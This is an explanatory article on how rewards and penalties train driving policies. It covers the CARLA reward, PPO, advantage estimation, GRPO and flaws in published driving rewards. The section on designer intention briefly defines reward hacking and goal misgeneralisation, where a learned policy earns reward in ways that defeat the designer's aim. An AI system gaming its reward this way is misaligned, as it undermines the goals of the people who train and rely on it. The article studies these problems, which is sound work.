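# How rewards and penalties in training shape learned driving and perception systems

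## What does it mean to train a driving system with rewards and penalties?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used it to teach programs backgammon and Go, and now use it to train driving systems. Almost all of the driving trials take place in a simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual car moves and what happens around it.

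*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes one such simulator and a car that learned to drive in it. CARLA starts each drive by placing the car in a virtual town with 2.9 km of road and setting a destination. About ten times a second, the driving software receives an observation containing the last two camera images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, the car's speed, its distance from the goal, any collision damage and an instruction such as "turn left". The software responds with an action, which sets the steering, throttle and brake. CARLA then moves the car and the traffic, calculates a reward and sends the next observation. The cycle repeats until the car reaches the goal, hits something or runs out of time.

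The policy is the learned function that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. A rollout is one simulated drive produced by the policy's own actions. The reward is the number that comes back after each step, and a negative reward is a penalty. Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed theirs like this:

rₜ = 1000(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 0.05(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − 0.00002(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − 2(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2(oₜ − oₜ₋₁)

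Here d is the distance still to go in kilometres, v is the speed in km/h and c is the accumulated collision damage. The fractions of the car's footprint on the sidewalk and in the oncoming lane are s and o. The car gains 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal, which takes a tenth of a second at a steady 36 km/h. It loses 1 point for putting half its footprint on the sidewalk. Every term measures a change since the last step, so a car that stays on the sidewalk loses the point only once and regains it when it leaves.

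Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a drive with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a 10-point crash penalty five seconds away lowers the present return by about 6 points, and one ten seconds away lowers it by about 3.7. Braking now reduces progress, but it can still raise the return if it prevents the crash. The learning algorithm is designed to shift the policy towards actions that raise the return.

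### Perception and planning

In a driving system, perception works out what is around the vehicle, planning chooses a path, and a controller turns that path into movements of the wheel and pedals. The system may learn any of these parts and leave the rest to hand-written code, so a claim that a car "learned to drive" is unclear unless we know which parts were learned.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues built one system that learned only perception. They trained a network on 2,500 labelled images to classify pixels as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or everything else. A hand-written planner then used one of five modes: follow the road, turn left, turn right, cross the intersection or stop for a hazard. In their reinforcement learning system, a single network learned the whole task, from pixels to driving controls. In many planning experiments, the simulator supplies the position of every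 car and pedestrian, and the policy learns only planning. A good score in these experiments is therefore not evidence that the car could detect pedestrians on its own.

Engineers have traditionally kept the parts separate because each then has a clear task and its faults are easier to trace. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module may improve on detection scores that have little to do with good planning. End-to-end systems train the parts together for the final driving task. They can still have recognisable stages inside them, as the influential UniAD does for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction. In the CARLA experiments, the modular system worked when its perception found the road and failed when it did not. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, it completed 50% of its drives down a straight,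 empty street, while an end-to-end network trained by imitation completed 80%.

### Labels, demonstrations and scores

Perception networks learn mostly through supervised learning, where the feedback is the right answer. A person marks the pedestrian in a photograph, the network produces its own marking, and the difference between the two shows exactly what to correct.

Imitation learning applies the same recipe to driving, with an expert's action as the right answer. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training minimises an average error that Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write as

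L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the expert did in it, π(sᵢ) is what the policy would do, ℓ measures the difference, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.

Reinforcement learning gets much less information from each step than imitation learning does. A penalty of 10 after a crash does not show which action was the mistake or what the car should have done instead. The mistake could have been the steering, the speed or a lane change four seconds earlier. Training has to include trying alternatives and comparing their returns, which takes a great deal of driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their imitation network on 14 hours of demonstrations and their reinforcement learning network on about 12 days of simulated driving. In traffic in the training town, the imitation network completed 83% of its drives and the reinforcement learning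 network completed 7%.

That result is old, and the comparison was not quite even. Twelve days was a short training run by the standards of the time, and the team could not run the usual search for good training settings. They also trained the imitation network, but not the reinforcement learning one, on varied and distorted images to make it robust. But the reinforcement learning car hit pedestrians less often in the unfamiliar town, driving 2.55 km between such collisions compared with 1.88 km for the imitation car, although it strayed into the oncoming lane far more often. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the large penalty for hitting pedestrians may be the reason.

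Learning from rewards takes a lot of driving, but it provides feedback in situations where no expert ever drove. For this reason, Guan and colleagues see reinforcement learning as a complement to imitation, useful for interacting with traffic and recovering from the policy's own mistakes. In its guide to training Alpamayo, a family of driving models, the chip maker NVIDIA uses recorded human driving first and rewards afterwards.

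### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose a policy holds a heading one degree too far to the right on a straight road at 50 km/h. An open-loop test feeds it frames from a recorded human drive and compares its output with what the human did. Each frame shows the car where the human had it, in the middle of the lane, so the error stays at one degree from the first frame to the last and the policy looks nearly perfect.

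In closed loop the car goes where the policy steers it. It drifts sideways at about 24 cm per second and reaches the lane marking, 85 cm away, in three and a half seconds. As it drifts, the camera shows the road from further off centre. The human driver never strayed that far, so the training recordings contain few such views, and the policy's next output may be off by two or five degrees. Developers of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, had already noticed this problem.

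One standard remedy is to include recoveries in the demonstrations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues nudged the steering at random moments during data collection, for half a second to two seconds each time, so that the data would include an expert getting back on course. Another standard method, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has an expert label the right action for the situations it reached, and adds those labels to the training set. Reinforcement learning addresses the problem directly because it trains on the policy's own rollouts. NVIDIA provides software for this called *AlpaGym*, which runs a policy in closed loop, scores the drives and trains on them.

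*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap in nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,282 hours of real driving in four cities. UrbanDriver, a network trained by imitation, scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and 0.68 in closed loop. A rule-based planner that follows the lane centre and adjusts its speed to the car ahead scored 0.30 and 0.73. The two tests use different measures, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.68 means little by itself. The change in ranking is more informative, because the rule-based planner did much worse than UrbanDriver on recordings but drove better in closed loop.

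Some of the rule-based planner's success may come from how the test simulates traffic. In one version of the closed-loop test, the surrounding cars follow nearly the same rule as the planner. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with learned traffic and found that rule-based planners lost their advantage. But the 0.73 comes from a version in which the traffic repeats the recording, so shared rules cannot explain all of the planner's success. Learned planners do worse on harder tests. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, cites closed-loop trials modelled on Euro NCAP crash scenarios, which are much harder than everyday driving. In those trials, UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end network, collided in 89% and 93% of runs.

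The usual open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, also has a flaw: it can give a better score to a plan that leaves the road than to one that stays in its lane. In an example from KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a human drives at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h falls far behind the recording, so its average error is 18.75 m. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 m off the road has an error of 0.90 m, about a twentieth as large.

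Open-loop testing still takes little compute, and better measures make it more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared results from the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive with those from NAVSIM, which scores a short plan on safety and progress. The rank correlation was 0.90, but the comparison covered only eight methods, and some pairs ranked in the opposite order on the two tests. Progress scores predicted closed-loop results better than collision-avoidance scores did (0.83 against 0.45), because cautious planners that did well in NAVSIM lost points in closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time.

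### Kinds of simulator

An object-level simulator represents a scene as boxes that move over a map. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents one such simulator, built from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. It sets up each scene from the first second of a real recording and computes the rest. It is fast because it doesn't produce camera images, and one graphics processor can advance sixteen scenes by a step in about 2.5 milliseconds. Without those images, such a simulator can train a planner but not a camera-based perception system.

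Photorealistic simulators produce the images too. CARLA renders them with a game engine, using buildings and cars that artists modelled. AlpaSim reconstructs scenes from real driving logs and, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) explains, renders the camera views from the car's new position at every step. Simulators that replay recordings don't need to render images. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the policy receives real sensor data once and outputs a four-second plan, which the simulator then plays out on a map. The images are real, but the policy never receives images showing the results of its own driving. Learned scene generators are the newest kind. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model that replaces AlpaSim's reconstruction and generates the camera frames.

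A simulator also has to control the other cars. The simplest method is to replay their recorded movements, as *DriveE2E* (2025) does even though its own car moves freely. Replayed traffic is realistic until the car under test does something the recorded human driver did not. If it brakes early, the car behind continues as recorded and runs into it. Rule-based traffic does react, usually by following the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front and their relative speed. Rahmani and colleagues argue that such rules miss much of the variety of real drivers. The choice of traffic model matters more for training than for testing, since Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can overfit to the simulated traffic it trains against.

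| Simulator | What the policy receives | What the benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Images from a game engine | In the original test, reaching a destination in time, and distance between infractions |
| nuPlan | Mostly object positions and maps from real drives | Closeness to the human driver in open loop; safety, progress, rule-keeping and comfort in closed loop |
| Waymax | Object positions, road layout and traffic lights | Progress along a route, collisions and leaving the road, in closed loop |
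| NAVSIM | Real camera and lidar data, once per scene | Safety, progress and comfort of one four-second plan |
| AlpaSim | Camera images re-rendered at every step | Driving private scenes in closed loop without crashing, leaving the road or stalling |

NAVSIM's benchmark score corrects the fault in the distance measure. It multiplies scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, so a plan that leaves the road scores zero however smooth it is. In a simplified version of this score, KE:SAI's slower drive gets 0.70 and the swerve gets zero.

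Another reason reinforcement learning depends on simulators is that a policy that learns from crashes has to crash, and early in training it does so constantly. In CARLA, a collision ends the training drive and a new drive begins. If the car has hit a pedestrian, the program deletes the figure and puts a new one somewhere else. Researchers can't use a real child to stage a child running into the road, and on real roads such moments are too rare to learn much from. Training also requires a lot of driving. Even in 2017, reinforcement learning commonly used hundreds of millions of steps, which amount to months of nonstop driving. Karnchanachari and colleagues note a few experiments on real cars, but these are exceptions.

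### From the designer's intention to the road

A designer might want a car that takes people across town safely, legally and promptly, but training uses only the written reward, which captures much less than that. NVIDIA's suggested first reward for Alpamayo adds up progress at a weight of 1, collisions at −10, driving off the road at −5 and distance from a reference path at −0.01. It is deliberately simple, and NVIDIA advises adding terms as failures appear. It has no term for red lights, so a car that runs one loses points only if it crashes or strays from the reference path. Mistakes in the code can also make the scoring differ from what the designer planned. The organisers of NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) found that their scoring had left off-road driving out of the nuPlan track. When a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, researchers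 call it reward hacking.

A policy can learn behaviour the designer didn't intend even when the reward is correct. If every stopped car in the training scenes has its brake lights on, a policy that brakes for obstacles earns the same return as one that brakes for red lights on the back of a car, and nothing in the training favours the one the designer wanted. But the second policy would not brake for a broken-down van whose dead battery has left its lights off. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

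All the driving scores quoted so far come from simulators or recordings. A system may perform differently in a real vehicle, because real tyres, cameras and drivers differ from simulated ones. This difference in performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

Different training problems can cause crashes that look the same to an observer. If a car hits a stopped truck, the penalty for collisions may have been too small, the policy may have learned to brake for lights rather than for stopped vehicles, or the simulated brakes may have worked better than the real ones. A larger penalty would help only in the first case.

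## How does a crash in simulation change what the system does next?

A crash does not immediately change the policy. The simulator returns the penalty and usually starts a new drive with the same policy. Training updates the policy only after collecting a large batch of driving, in which the crash may be one step among hundreds of thousands. The update then affects every car the policy controls.

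A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO repeats a cycle in which the policy drives, and the program then estimates how good each action turned out to be and adjusts the network to make the better actions more likely.

### One training cycle

The cycle begins with driving recorded from many copies of the simulator running in parallel. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once in a simulator called Gigaflow and recorded 128 steps per car, about 38 seconds of driving, before each update. The policy assigns a probability to each available action and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so cars in nearly identical situations try different things.

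The program then uses the recordings to compute the return from each step onwards. A crash lowers the return of every earlier step.

A return on its own is a poor measure of an action because it also depends on the situation. A car that brakes well behind a skidding lorry may still get a low return. PPO therefore trains a second network, the value network, to estimate the average return the policy gets from a given situation. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and a target computed from the recorded rewards.

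Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a car at every point on a stretch of road and mapped their value network's estimates to see what it had learned. The network gave low values to a car taking a sharp corner fast and to a car standing still in front of another approaching at 36 km/h. As they raised the placed car's speed, the low-value area shifted to the road behind the other car.

The value network also helps when a simulated drive is cut off before the car finishes its journey. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies that they hope to put on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Their simulated drives stop after 20, 30 or 40 seconds, and they add the network's estimate of the reward the car would have received afterwards. They add nothing if the drive ended in a crash, because the car would have received no further reward.

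With values in hand, the program can compute advantages. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the advantage as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the average return over all the actions the policy might take there. A positive advantage means that the action did better than the policy usually does from that situation.

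The last step changes the network, using an estimate called the policy gradient:

ĝ = Êₜ[ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) Âₜ ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t. The gradient, ∇θ, gives the direction of change in θ that would raise the log of that probability fastest. Âₜ is the estimated advantage, which sets how far to move in that direction and reverses the direction when the action did badly. Êₜ averages over the steps in the batch, and ĝ is the resulting direction for the whole network. The logarithm keeps a favoured action from gaining probability just because it appears more often in the batch.

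After a crash or other bad result, training makes the network less likely to repeat the actions it took beforehand, whether or not they were the cause. The formula doesn't use the physics of the crash, so only averaging over many drives distinguishes the actions that cause crashes from those that happen to precede them.

### A junction example

In the following example, the crash risk, waiting time and discount are invented, but the rewards come from Sisask and colleagues, who give 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and subtract C(1 + 0.1v) for a collision at v metres per second. With C at its maximum of 1, a crash at 10 m/s (36 km/h) subtracts 2 points.

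A car reaches a junction while another car approaches from the side. If the first car goes, it has a 0.9 probability of reaching its waypoint, for a reward of 0.25, and a 0.1 probability of crashing, for a penalty of 2. Going is worth 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.025 on average. If the car brakes, it gets the same 0.25 reward three seconds later. With a discount of 0.99 per 0.1-second step, braking is worth 0.25 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.185.

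Suppose the policy currently goes 60% of the time. Its average return at this junction is 0.6 × 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.185, or about 0.089, and a well-trained value network would output that number. Subtracting this average from each return gives the advantages.

| What happens | Share of visits | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes and gets through | 54% | 0.25 | +0.161 |
| Goes and crashes | 6% | −2 | −2.089 |
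| Brakes | 40% | 0.185 | +0.096 |

Going has an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.161 − 0.1 × 2.089, or about −0.064, so training should make the policy go less often. Nine in ten of the samples in which the car goes have a positive advantage and make going more likely, but the tenth has an advantage of −2.089, which outweighs the other nine's total of 1.449.

To see the size of the change, suppose the probability of going is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single adjustable number. At 60%, the gradient of the log probability is 0.4 for going and −0.6 for braking. Multiplying these gradients by the advantages and averaging over the table gives −0.038. If training changes θ by exactly that amount, a crash in one car out of every seventeen lowers the probability of going from 60% to 59.1%. The cycle then starts again with new rollouts.

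The example ignores the rest of the drive. In the Tartu simulator, a crash with C at 0.5 or more ends the drive, so the car also misses every later waypoint. Braking delays those waypoints by three seconds. If the car could expect another waypoint every five seconds indefinitely, with no further risk, braking would still be better than going, but its advantage would shrink from 0.16 to about 0.10.

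### Keeping each update small

Rollouts are expensive, so it makes sense to train on each batch several times. But the policy gradient is only right for the policy that collected the data. After the first adjustment the batch is slightly out of date, and repeated passes over it can change the policy drastically. PPO limits this with a clipped objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

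L(θ) = Êₜ[ min( ρₜ(θ) Âₜ , clip(ρₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ) ]

ρₜ(θ) = πθ(aₜ | sₜ) / πθ_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio ρₜ (rho) is the probability that the network now gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability it gave that action during the rollouts, when its weights were θ_old. It starts at 1. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is typically 0.2. The min takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

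At the junction, the system started with a 60% probability of choosing to go. A sample in which the car got through pushes that probability up, but stops having an effect once it reaches 72%, which is 1.2 times the starting value. A sample in which the car crashed pushes the probability down, and stops having an effect once it falls to 48%.

The min matters when an update goes in the wrong direction. Suppose other samples have raised the probability of going from 60% to 90%, a ratio of 1.5. For the crash sample, the clipped term is 1.2 × −2.089 = −2.51 and the unclipped term is 1.5 × −2.089 = −3.13. The min keeps −3.13, so the crash sample still pushes the probability back down. With clipping alone, the term would be fixed at −2.51 and the crash sample would have no effect on the update.

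Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. With ε at 0.2, the average was 0.82. Without any limit on policy changes it was −0.39, worse than acting at random, though a single task made the average negative. An alternative that penalises large changes to the policy reached 0.74 at best. None of these tasks involved driving. On most of 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than another algorithm, ACER, but ACER more often had the better final score. Gigaflow also uses an ε of 0.2 and trains on each batch three times.

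### Crediting early actions

In the junction example, one decision leads directly to one result, but on a real drive, dozens of actions may come between a mistake and the crash it causes. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which actions mattered. The return after an early action includes the effects of all the later ones, so it becomes noisier as the drive gets longer.

The value network can shorten this delay. At each step, the program computes an error:

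δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The error at each step is the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. In the junction example, if the value estimate falls from 0.089 to −1.5 as soon as the car pulls out in front of the other one, the error at that step is 0.99 × (−1.5) − 0.089, or about −1.57, before any crash has happened. The error at the crash itself is only −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5, because the estimate was already low, so most of the penalty is assigned to the decision to pull out.

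But this works only if the value network's estimate falls when the situation becomes dangerous. If the estimate had stayed at 0.089, the decision to pull out would have received almost no penalty, and the last small steering movement would have received −2.089. More driving would not necessarily fix this. Schulman and his co-authors warn in the 2015 paper that more samples can compensate for noise, but a systematic error in the estimates can lead to a poor policy however many samples are used.

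Their method, generalised advantage estimation, mixes the two sources of information:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ (lambda) at 0, the advantage uses only the next step and relies heavily on the value network. With λ at 1, the sum equals the recorded return minus V(sₜ), which is noisy but unaffected by the network's errors about later situations. Gigaflow uses a λ of 0.95 and a γ of 0.999 with steps of 0.3 seconds, so an error four seconds after an action counts about half as much as an immediate one.

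The discount also affects how actions are credited with later consequences. Schulman and colleagues point out that it effectively drops consequences much further away than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps (ten seconds) in the junction example and 1,000 steps (five minutes) in Gigaflow. Waiting three seconds at the junction reduces the reward by 26% with the first discount and 1% with the second, so some of the impatience in the example comes from the discount rather than from the reward. A lower discount factor reduces noise but, as *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) explains, also biases the policy towards short-sighted actions.

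Even with Gigaflow's high discount factor, later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones. So Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept simulated red lights to ten seconds or less, to ensure that a car with a substantial penalty for running them would never gain by doing so.

### Rare crashes and untried actions

If going has a 10% chance of causing a crash, a batch in which the car goes ten times has a 35% chance of containing no crash (0.9¹⁰). All ten samples then encourage going, and the update makes the policy more likely to take that risk. Larger batches make this less likely, which is one reason for training on hundreds of thousands of steps at a time. *Generalized Advantage Estimation for Distributional Policy Gradients* (2025) notes that noisy estimates usually make learning unstable and slow to converge.

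Crashes also become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves less evidence to learn from. Once the policy goes at the junction only 5% of the time, it crashes once in 200 visits. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), self-play needs billions of steps of experience to reach human-level or better performance. For policies that drive from camera images, the paper's method replaces reinforcement learning with a form of DAgger, which needs less experience.

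A policy also gets no feedback on actions it never tries. If it went at every visit, its average return would be 0.025. Getting through would have an advantage of +0.225 and crashing −2.025, and their effects would cancel over many visits. The data would contain no examples of braking, which earns 0.185, so training would not move the policy toward it. To prevent this, PPO can add an entropy bonus to its objective, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. Gigaflow includes one with a weight of 0.01.

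Trying an action once may not be enough. The example treats braking as a single decision, but a policy that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds has to choose braking repeatedly. If it has a 40% chance of braking at each step, the odds of holding the brake for three seconds are about one in a trillion. With 0.3-second steps, they are about one in ten thousand. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues arrived at 0.3-second steps through an automated search over training settings, and such long steps may have worked partly because they made exploration easier.

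### Discarding uninformative samples

Gigaflow's cars soon spend most of their time driving in orderly lines between intersections. The value network predicts the returns on these stretches well, so the advantages are close to zero and the samples hardly change the policy. Processing them still takes as much computing time as processing samples from a crash.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discard samples with small advantages, a technique they call advantage filtering. After each round of rollouts, the program finds the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring sign, and updates a running average of these maxima. It then drops every sample whose advantage, again ignoring sign, is smaller than 1% of that average. Because the threshold moves with the data, the designer doesn't have to reset it if the penalty for a crash changes from −2 to −200.

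Once the junction policy has learned to brake 95% of the time, its average return is 0.177. Braking then has an advantage of only +0.008, while a crash has an advantage of −2.177. If crashes set the maximum absolute advantage, the filter's threshold is about 0.022, so it discards all of the braking samples and keeps every sample in which the car went, including the safe ones at +0.073.

The Gigaflow paper says in its main text that filtering discarded up to 80% of samples. Its appendix gives an average of about 80% over all of training and more than 90% early on. Filtering raised the training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second and, to the researchers' surprise, also improved the final policy. In a comparison using about 30% of the compute of the full training run, the version without filtering levelled off at a substantially lower score on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach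 up to 5% of its goals in time. This is one comparison in one project, where simulating driving takes unusually little compute. Filtering saves less when producing the rollouts takes most of the compute, and it can't add crashes that never occurred in them.

### Comparing several attempts at one scene

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model trained on mathematics problems. The model answers each question several times, and training compares the answers with one another. Applied to driving, a simulator would start the same scene G times, let the policy drive each one, and compute the returns R₁ to R_G. Attempt i then gets the advantage

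Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

The group's mean return replaces the value network's estimate. Dividing by the standard deviation (std), which measures how widely the returns are spread, puts every scene on the same scale.

The rest of the method resembles PPO. The objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has the same clipped ratio and an extra penalty, β D_KL(πθ ‖ π_ref). D_KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference policy, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a car, the reference could be the policy produced by imitation learning.

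The DeepSeek-V3 report also notes that a value network is typically as large as the policy, so removing it saves a great deal when the policy is a large language model. The saving would be small in Gigaflow, whose two networks have only three million adjustable numbers each.

Dividing by the standard deviation can push the policy towards the riskier action when crashes are rare. In a group of eight attempts at the junction, with the same rewards as before, the car might go five times and brake three times. If one of the five crashes, the crash gets an advantage of −2.64, each successful crossing gets +0.42 and each braking attempt gets +0.33, so the update makes braking more likely. But 59% of such groups contain no crash. The returns then differ only by the 0.065 lost by waiting, and dividing by their tiny spread turns this into +0.77 for going and −1.29 for braking. Averaged over many such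 groups, with and without crashes, the updates would make the policy go more often, even though braking is better.

Subtracting the mean without dividing would avoid this error. Larger groups would too, because nearly all of them would contain a crash. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per question than PPO does, because an attempt's advantage is based entirely on comparison with the others in its group.

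GRPO also does less to solve the credit assignment problem. In its basic form, it gives every word of an answer the same advantage, and in a car it would do the same for every action in an attempt. If a 20-second drive ends in a crash, a good lane change in the first few seconds gets the same −2.64 as the decision to pull out. Starting the scene just before the junction would reduce the problem, because fewer unrelated actions would share the penalty.

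## What goes into a driving reward, and how do designers get it wrong?

PPO and GRPO optimize whatever reward they are given, so the designer has to express good driving as a single number. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the usual reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many designers also add separate terms for leaving the road and for lane position.

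| Term | Common form | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Points for speed, for distance covered or for arriving | Points for speed also go to a car driving the wrong way |
| Collision | A fixed penalty, sometimes larger at high speed or for hitting a person | A near miss costs nothing |
| Leaving the road | A penalty, often with the end of the drive | Discourages swerving onto an empty verge to avoid a crash |
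| Traffic rules | Penalties for speeding, running red lights or following too closely | Makes no exception when a driver has to break one rule to keep a more important one |
| Comfort | Penalties for hard acceleration, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) or sharp steering | Penalties for hard braking also apply in an emergency |
| Lane position | A penalty that grows with distance from the lane centre | Discourages moving over to give a cyclist room |

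Some designers penalize near misses based on time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer this to a penalty based on distance, because a small gap isn't always dangerous, while a short time to collision calls for an immediate response. They also found that several published rewards had no comfort term.

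Even a sensible progress term can have odd effects. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, consider a term that rewards every metre of the route equally. A taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels.

Most designers simply add the terms up, often with a weight on each:

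r = w₁·r_safety + w₂·r_progress + w₃·r_comfort + w₄·r_rules

The weights in a reward set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. In 2019, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka trained a car on a simulated roundabout with a reward that Knox and colleagues list in full. The car earns the most at 5 m/s, where it gets 4.9 points every tenth of a second. It loses 10 points for a crash, plus 1 for leaving the lane, and it earns that many in less than a quarter of a second of driving. The crash also ends the drive, and the points the car then misses matter far more than the penalty.

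Abouelazm and colleagues note that designers have little guidance for choosing weights and that the best weights may change from one manoeuvre to another. One alternative is to rank the objectives, so that comfort matters only when choosing between actions that are already safe enough. But designers then have to set the threshold for "safe enough", and a strict ranking can't treat two objectives as equally important. Gigaflow randomises the weights across cars instead of using a single set.

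### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. They then applied eight checks, which need only the reward and some arithmetic or judgement. Failing any of the first four checks suggests a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

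| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than for its results | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A higher return for a drive that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
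| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that raises the return | No blatant cases, but one racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Results that matter but earn or cost nothing | No count; one example is progress without comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result | No count; one example is separate penalties for collisions and repair bills |
| Trial and error | Repeated changes to the reward until the policy drives well | All 8 teams that described their process worked this way |
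| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount, step length or what ends a drive | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

Reward shaping means adding points for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results. One paper in the review penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Deciding what counts as shaping takes some judgement, since nobody has written down the true reward for driving. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping said which terms described the real goal and which were there only to guide learning, so a reader can't tell what the designers would have been willing to give up.

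To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well and crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Everyone would presumably prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. (They left out the tenth because its simulator didn't allow collisions.)

The reward used in the original CARLA experiments is one of the seven. On a 1 km route, it gives about 501 points for driving 500 m and crashing, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving safely. Knox and colleagues assume that total damage counts as 1, which is then multiplied by a weight of 0.00002. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe their penalty for hitting pedestrians as large, so they may have measured damage on a different scale, but the penalty for a crash would have to be about 500 points to make crashing score lower than staying parked. Arriving safely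 still scores highest, so the reward doesn't encourage deliberate crashes, but it does encourage driving even when a crash is very likely.

Knox and colleagues suspect that designing a reward by trial and error, correcting it each time something goes wrong, fits it to one algorithm and one length of training. If a team tunes the reward's weights on short runs and then trains the final policy for much longer, the policy could develop behaviour that never appeared in the short runs. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the team used while tuning it.

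### How much risk a reward accepts

The two rewards that ranked the drives correctly still tolerated a lot of crashes. One, from a 2018 study of intersections by Isele and colleagues, gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues put the return at 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. They then looked for the success rate p at which driving and waiting are worth the same:

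−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.835, so trying to cross is worthwhile as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of attempts, or about one crash every 110 metres. The most cautious reward in the review allowed one crash every 1.02 km, which is about 2,000 times the crash rate the team estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

The same test works on the junction example from the previous section. Getting through earned 0.25, braking first was worth 0.185 because of the delay, and a crash cost 2. If q is the chance of a crash, going and braking are worth the same when

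0.25(1 − q) − 2q = 0.185

so q = 0.065/2.25, or about 2.9%. A fully trained policy would accept a crash in one crossing out of 35 to save three seconds.

| Crash penalty | Highest risk worth taking to save three seconds | Highest risk at which going beats standing still forever |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% (1 in 35) | 11% (1 in 9) |
| 20 | 0.32% (1 in 311) | 1.2% (1 in 81) |
| 200 | 0.032% (1 in 3,077) | 0.12% (1 in 801) |

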